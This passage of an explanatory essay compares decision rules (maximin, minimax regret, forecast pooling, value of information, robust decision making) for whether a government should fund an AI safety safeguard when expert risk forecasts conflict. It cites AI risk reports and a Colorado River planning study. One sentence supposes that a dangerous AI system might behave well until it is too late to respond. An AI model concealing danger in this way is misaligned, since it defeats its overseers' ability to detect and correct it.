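| Build | 1 + 16 = 17 | 1 + 0.096 = 1.096 |
| Don't build | 20 | 0.12 |

The first rule is maximin expected utility. For each option, you find the forecast that makes it look worst, then choose the option whose worst result is best. The worst result is 17 for building and 20 for not building, so the government builds.

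Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proved that a person's choices follow this rule, for some set of probabilities, exactly when the choices meet five conditions. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, which means that the person likes a hedge between two equally good options at least as much as either option. For example, suppose someone doesn't mind which color to bet on in Ellsberg's urn of unknown proportions. Letting a fair coin choose the color gives them a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the urn, and if they are averse to uncertainty, they like this at least as much as either bet.

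The theorem shows that the rule is coherent. But Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of probabilities from a person's choices, so a government can't use the theorem to decide which experts' forecasts to put in the set.

The second rule is minimax regret. An option's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best option under the same forecast, and you choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the chance is 20%, not building costs 3 units more than building. If the chance is 0.12%, building costs 0.976 units more than not building. The largest regrets are therefore 3 for not building and 0.976 for building, so the government builds under this rule too.

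Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio recommend this rule in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (2021) for choosing how far to cut carbon emissions when climate models disagree. They object to averaging the models because nobody has a good reason to weight them equally, and because a model's success in reproducing the past climate is only weakly linked to how well it predicts. They find maximin too conservative because it makes policy depend on the most pessimistic model. Their example assumes that one of six climate models is right, so it doesn't account for an error that all six share.

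### Where the rules separate

If the safeguard costs 1 unit, only the logarithmic pool leads to a decision not to build it. The table shows the highest cost at which each rule leads to building it, for the original two forecasts and for the invented panel of five used earlier (0.01%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%).

| Rule | Two forecasts | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 0.34 | 0.30 |
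| Median | 2.01 | 0.40 |
| Linear pool | 2.01 | 2.10 |
| Minimax regret | 2.01 | 4.00 |
| Maximin | 4.00 | 8.00 |

With two forecasts, a safeguard that costs 3 units passes only under maximin. Every method in the table approves a safeguard that costs less than 0.024 units, because even the sceptics' forecast justifies it, and rejects one that costs more than 4, because even the concerned group's forecast doesn't justify it. In those cases the government can ignore the dispute. The upper limit is 167 times the lower, the same ratio as between the two forecasts, so the more the experts disagree, the more decisions depend on how the government combines their views.

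With two forecasts, minimax regret and an equal-weight linear pool give the same limit on what to spend on the safeguard. If the safeguard costs c, the maximum regrets from buying it and not buying it are equal when c − 0.024 = 4 − c. This puts c halfway between 0.024 and 4, which is also the safeguard's value at the average probability. A government that uses minimax regret because it can't justify equal weights would therefore make the same decision as one that averages. With more than two forecasts, the limits can differ, because minimax regret depends only on the highest and lowest forecasts.

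Minimax regret also has the odd weakness that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the safeguard costs 2.1 units. The largest regret is 1.9 for not building and 2.08 for building, so the government doesn't build. Now suppose there is also a larger program that costs 4 units and cuts the chance of the loss by 35%. If the chance is 20%, this program is the best option, and the regret for doing nothing rises to 3. The largest regret is still 2.08 for the safeguard, and it is 3.96 for the larger program. The government therefore builds the safeguard, even though the safeguard's costs and benefits haven't changed.

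### When one alarmed expert decides

Under maximin, only the highest forecast matters in a decision like this one, so one alarmed expert can outweigh any number of calm ones. Maximin also rewards exaggeration, because an expert who wants the safeguard can get it by stating a high enough number.

Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, note that forecasts can range from 10% to 40% whether nine experts out of ten say 40% or only one does. They suggest that the decision-maker instead consider a range of weightings of the experts and assume the worst one. This method is the same as a linear pool if she allows only one weighting, and the same as maximin on the full range of forecasts if she allows every possible weighting.

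Suppose nine experts put the chance of the loss at 0.12% and one puts it at 20%. Under ordinary maximin, the government builds the safeguard. Under the linear pool with equal weights, the chance is 2.1%, and it doesn't. If it is willing to give the alarmed expert a weight of anywhere from 5% to 20%, the highest probability it has to consider is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.12% = 4.1%.

The safeguard is then worth at most 0.82 units, so the government doesn't build it. The government has given the lone expert more influence than an equal-weight average would, without letting that expert decide alone.

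Crès and colleagues also prove that this method gives the same answer whether the decision-maker combines the experts' probabilities or their valuations of each option. An official could therefore ask each expert what the safeguard is worth without seeing their probabilities. But someone still has to choose the range of weights, and Keith would object to basing it on how many experts hold each view.

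### Disputed losses and risky precautions

So far, everyone has agreed that the loss is 100 units. For a real catastrophe, people may disagree about the size of the loss as much as about its probability. With a loss of L units, the safeguard is worth building when p is above 5/L, so even a 20% chance doesn't justify it if L is less than 25, and even a 0.12% chance does if L is more than about 4,200. Estimates of the loss from extinction could easily differ by more than that between someone who counts only the people alive today and someone who also counts all future generations. These two people might disagree about the safeguard even if they gave the same forecast.

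Climate policy has the same difficulty. Manski and colleagues point out that economists still dispute how much damage warming does and how much weight to give future generations. They also report that estimates of the long-run cost of cutting emissions differ by up to a factor of ten. Minimax regret can handle disputed costs as well as disputed probabilities, but someone must first list the costs to consider, and the most extreme figure on the list can determine the result.

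Precautions can also do harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, lists several harms of regulating AI too early or badly. Rules can favor large companies over startups, concentrate power by restricting openly available models, and block defensive uses of AI. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the innovations lost as a result.

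Maximin is very sensitive to such risks, so it favors a precaution only when the government assumes the precaution is safe or nearly so. Suppose a critic thinks the safeguard could itself cause a 100-unit loss, perhaps by leaving the most advanced AI to a more careless rival. If the government adds this risk to the worst case, the worst-case loss from building is 17 units plus 100 times the chance that the safeguard backfires. If that chance is more than 3%, the total exceeds 20 and maximin favors doing nothing.

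Sarma and colleagues also warn that a very bad possible outcome can justify almost any amount of spending on safety. Using numbers at least sets a limit, which is 2.01 units under minimax regret in the original example. But the limit rises with the assumed loss, so anyone who can claim a larger loss without having to defend it can justify spending more.

### What it is worth to know who is right

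Instead of choosing a rule, a government could pay for research into which group is right. Suppose it considers the two groups equally likely to be right. Without more information it should build, at an expected total cost of

0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 1.096 = 9.05.

If it could find out which group is right before deciding, it would build only if the concerned group is. The expected cost would be

0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 8.56.

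The difference, 0.49 units, is the most the government should pay for the answer. It is almost half the cost of the safeguard, because half the time the answer would save the government from building something it doesn't need.

The value of the answer depends on how sure the government already is. If the government gives the concerned group a 90% chance of being right, the answer is worth only 0.1 units, since it would probably confirm the plan to build. The answer is worth most, 0.74 units, when the government puts that chance at about 25% and has no preference between building and not building.

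Research rarely gives a certain answer. Suppose a study identifies the right group three times out of four. If it favors the sceptics, the government should still give the concerned group a 25% chance, and building is still slightly better. The study can't change the decision, so it is worth nothing to this government, though it might be worth something to one facing a different price. A study that is right four times out of five would be worth 0.09 units. A crux is therefore useful for a decision only if it can move forecasts past the point where the best option changes.

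Suppose the government waits for a definite answer, but there is a chance q that it comes too late to build the safeguard. If the concerned group is right, a late answer leads to a loss of 3 units. Compared with having the answer today, the average loss is 0.5 × 3 × q = 1.5q from waiting and 0.49 from building now. Waiting is therefore better only if q is below about a third.

### Plans that do acceptably in every model

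Robust decision making is a method for choosing plans that work acceptably under many assumptions, even if they aren't the best under any one of them. Planners use it under deep uncertainty, which *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) defines as a situation where nobody can determine how likely different future conditions are, people have conflicting goals, and the results of decisions are unpredictable.

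Planners often start with a forecast and look for the best response to it. In robust decision making, they start with a plan, simulate it in many possible futures, and look for the conditions that make it fail. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. They don't need to ask how likely the conditions are until the end, when they know which probabilities would affect the choice.

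The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River. The river supplies nearly 40 million people, and researchers disagreed about how much climate change would reduce its flow. The study simulated the river until 2060 in 23,508 futures, which combined different flows, levels of demand and operating rules. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, a major reservoir, above 1,000 feet. The existing system was likely to miss this goal if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow also averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought.

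The planners then tested four packages of measures, such as desalination, water recycling and conservation. The simulated managers added measures one at a time, and only when reservoir levels or recent flows dropped below a set point. When the river was declining, the broadest package was among the best at protecting the lake, but it cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package focused on the environment cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well. No package was best in every future, but the states could start with the measures they were least likely to regret.

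These measures together would probably not be enough if the chance of a severe decline in the river's flow were about 30% or higher. A planner deciding whether to consider more drastic changes therefore only has to judge whether the chance is above that level, just as the government in the safeguard example only has to judge whether the risk is above 5%.

The same approach could improve the safeguard. Suppose the government wants a plan that costs at most 0.9 units more than the best option under either forecast. Building now narrowly fails this test, and not building fails it badly. The government could instead spend 0.3 units on preparation and another 0.8 to finish the safeguard if warning signs appear. If the signs appear exactly when the concerned group is right, this plan costs 17.1 units under their forecast and 0.42 under the sceptics'. Its largest regret is 0.3, far below that of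 either original option.

The improvement depends on the warning signs. Water managers can measure a reservoir and have records of past flows and a working simulation of the river. Nobody has a comparable simulation of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and a dangerous system might behave well until it is too late to respond. The planners' standard is also a judgment. If the government had accepted a regret of up to 1 unit instead of 0.9, building now would have passed.

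### What institutions do with conflicting estimates

Official reviews of AI risk mostly describe the disagreement and leave governments to choose a decision rule. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations, but makes no policy recommendations. On jobs, it reports that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. On AI progress until 2030, it treats a slowdown, a continuation of current trends and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible, and illustrates the range with four OECD scenarios. It also uses forecasts of AI capabilities developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

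Its executive summary gives no probability that people will lose control of AI. It explains what such a loss would involve, which abilities AI would need, and that current systems lack them but are improving. This lets readers see the reasons for concern without a number that many of the contributors would reject. However, the summary also expresses the hope that institutions will respond to risks in proportion to how severe and likely they are, which a government can't do without at least a rough idea of the likelihood.

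Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may get stuck with policies that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. These are the same two regrets as in the safeguard example, but their description lacks the numbers needed to tell which is larger.

In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts of when AGI will arrive to identify scenarios to prepare for, rather than to optimize for one date. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues consider waiting for consensus unworkable because experts may disagree until events prove one side right. They also find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers and superforecasters.

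It recommends starting with measures that are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. For other policies, the right time to act depends on the subject:

- Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, before companies release them.
- Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are.
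- Help for workers can respond to visible effects on jobs, though governments need to set up the programs in advance.

This is close to robust decision making, but without the simulations that would show when each policy fails. The review recommends setting clear triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks on their own. It also notes that AI has already passed several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and that policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. A plan that relies on warning signs can therefore fail even if the signs appear on time, because governments may not react.

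The review also explains why officials make little use of forecasts. They can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change it. In the safeguard example, the assumed one-fifth fall in the chance matters as much as the chance itself, but most surveys of AI risk cover only the chance. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covered both. Its experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% if they assumed pragmatic measures, so if catastrophic harm is a loss of 100 units, those measures reduce the expected loss by 9.5 units.

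Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks governments shouldn't wait for better evidence before acting. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he gives a 50% estimate of the risk of extinction to show that several basic debates about AI are still open, and doesn't claim the number is precise. He doubts that these debates will be settled before it is too late to change course. He expects what people do in the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, and he wants to pause AI development now.

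Reed's summary of an interview with Irving gives one reason to expect answers to come late. AI companies have plausible plans for keeping more advanced systems under control, but all the evidence for those plans comes from models that are less capable than people in important ways. The decisive test would have to use a system that would already be dangerous if the plans failed.

If Irving is right about the timing, the chance that the answer comes too late is well above a third. A government that considers the two groups in the 2023 study equally likely to be right should therefore build the safeguard now. It doesn't need to accept his 50% estimate, which doesn't follow just from the debates being unresolved. If a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and each has an even chance of going wrong once the earlier ones have, the overall chance is 12.5%, which is still more than enough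 to justify the safeguard.

A pause is harder to justify because it would cost much more. If it halved the risk of a 100-unit loss, it would be worth up to 25 units at Irving's 50%, 10 at the concerned group's 20%, and 0.06 at the sceptics' 0.12%. A sceptic could therefore agree with everything Irving says about timing and still oppose a pause.
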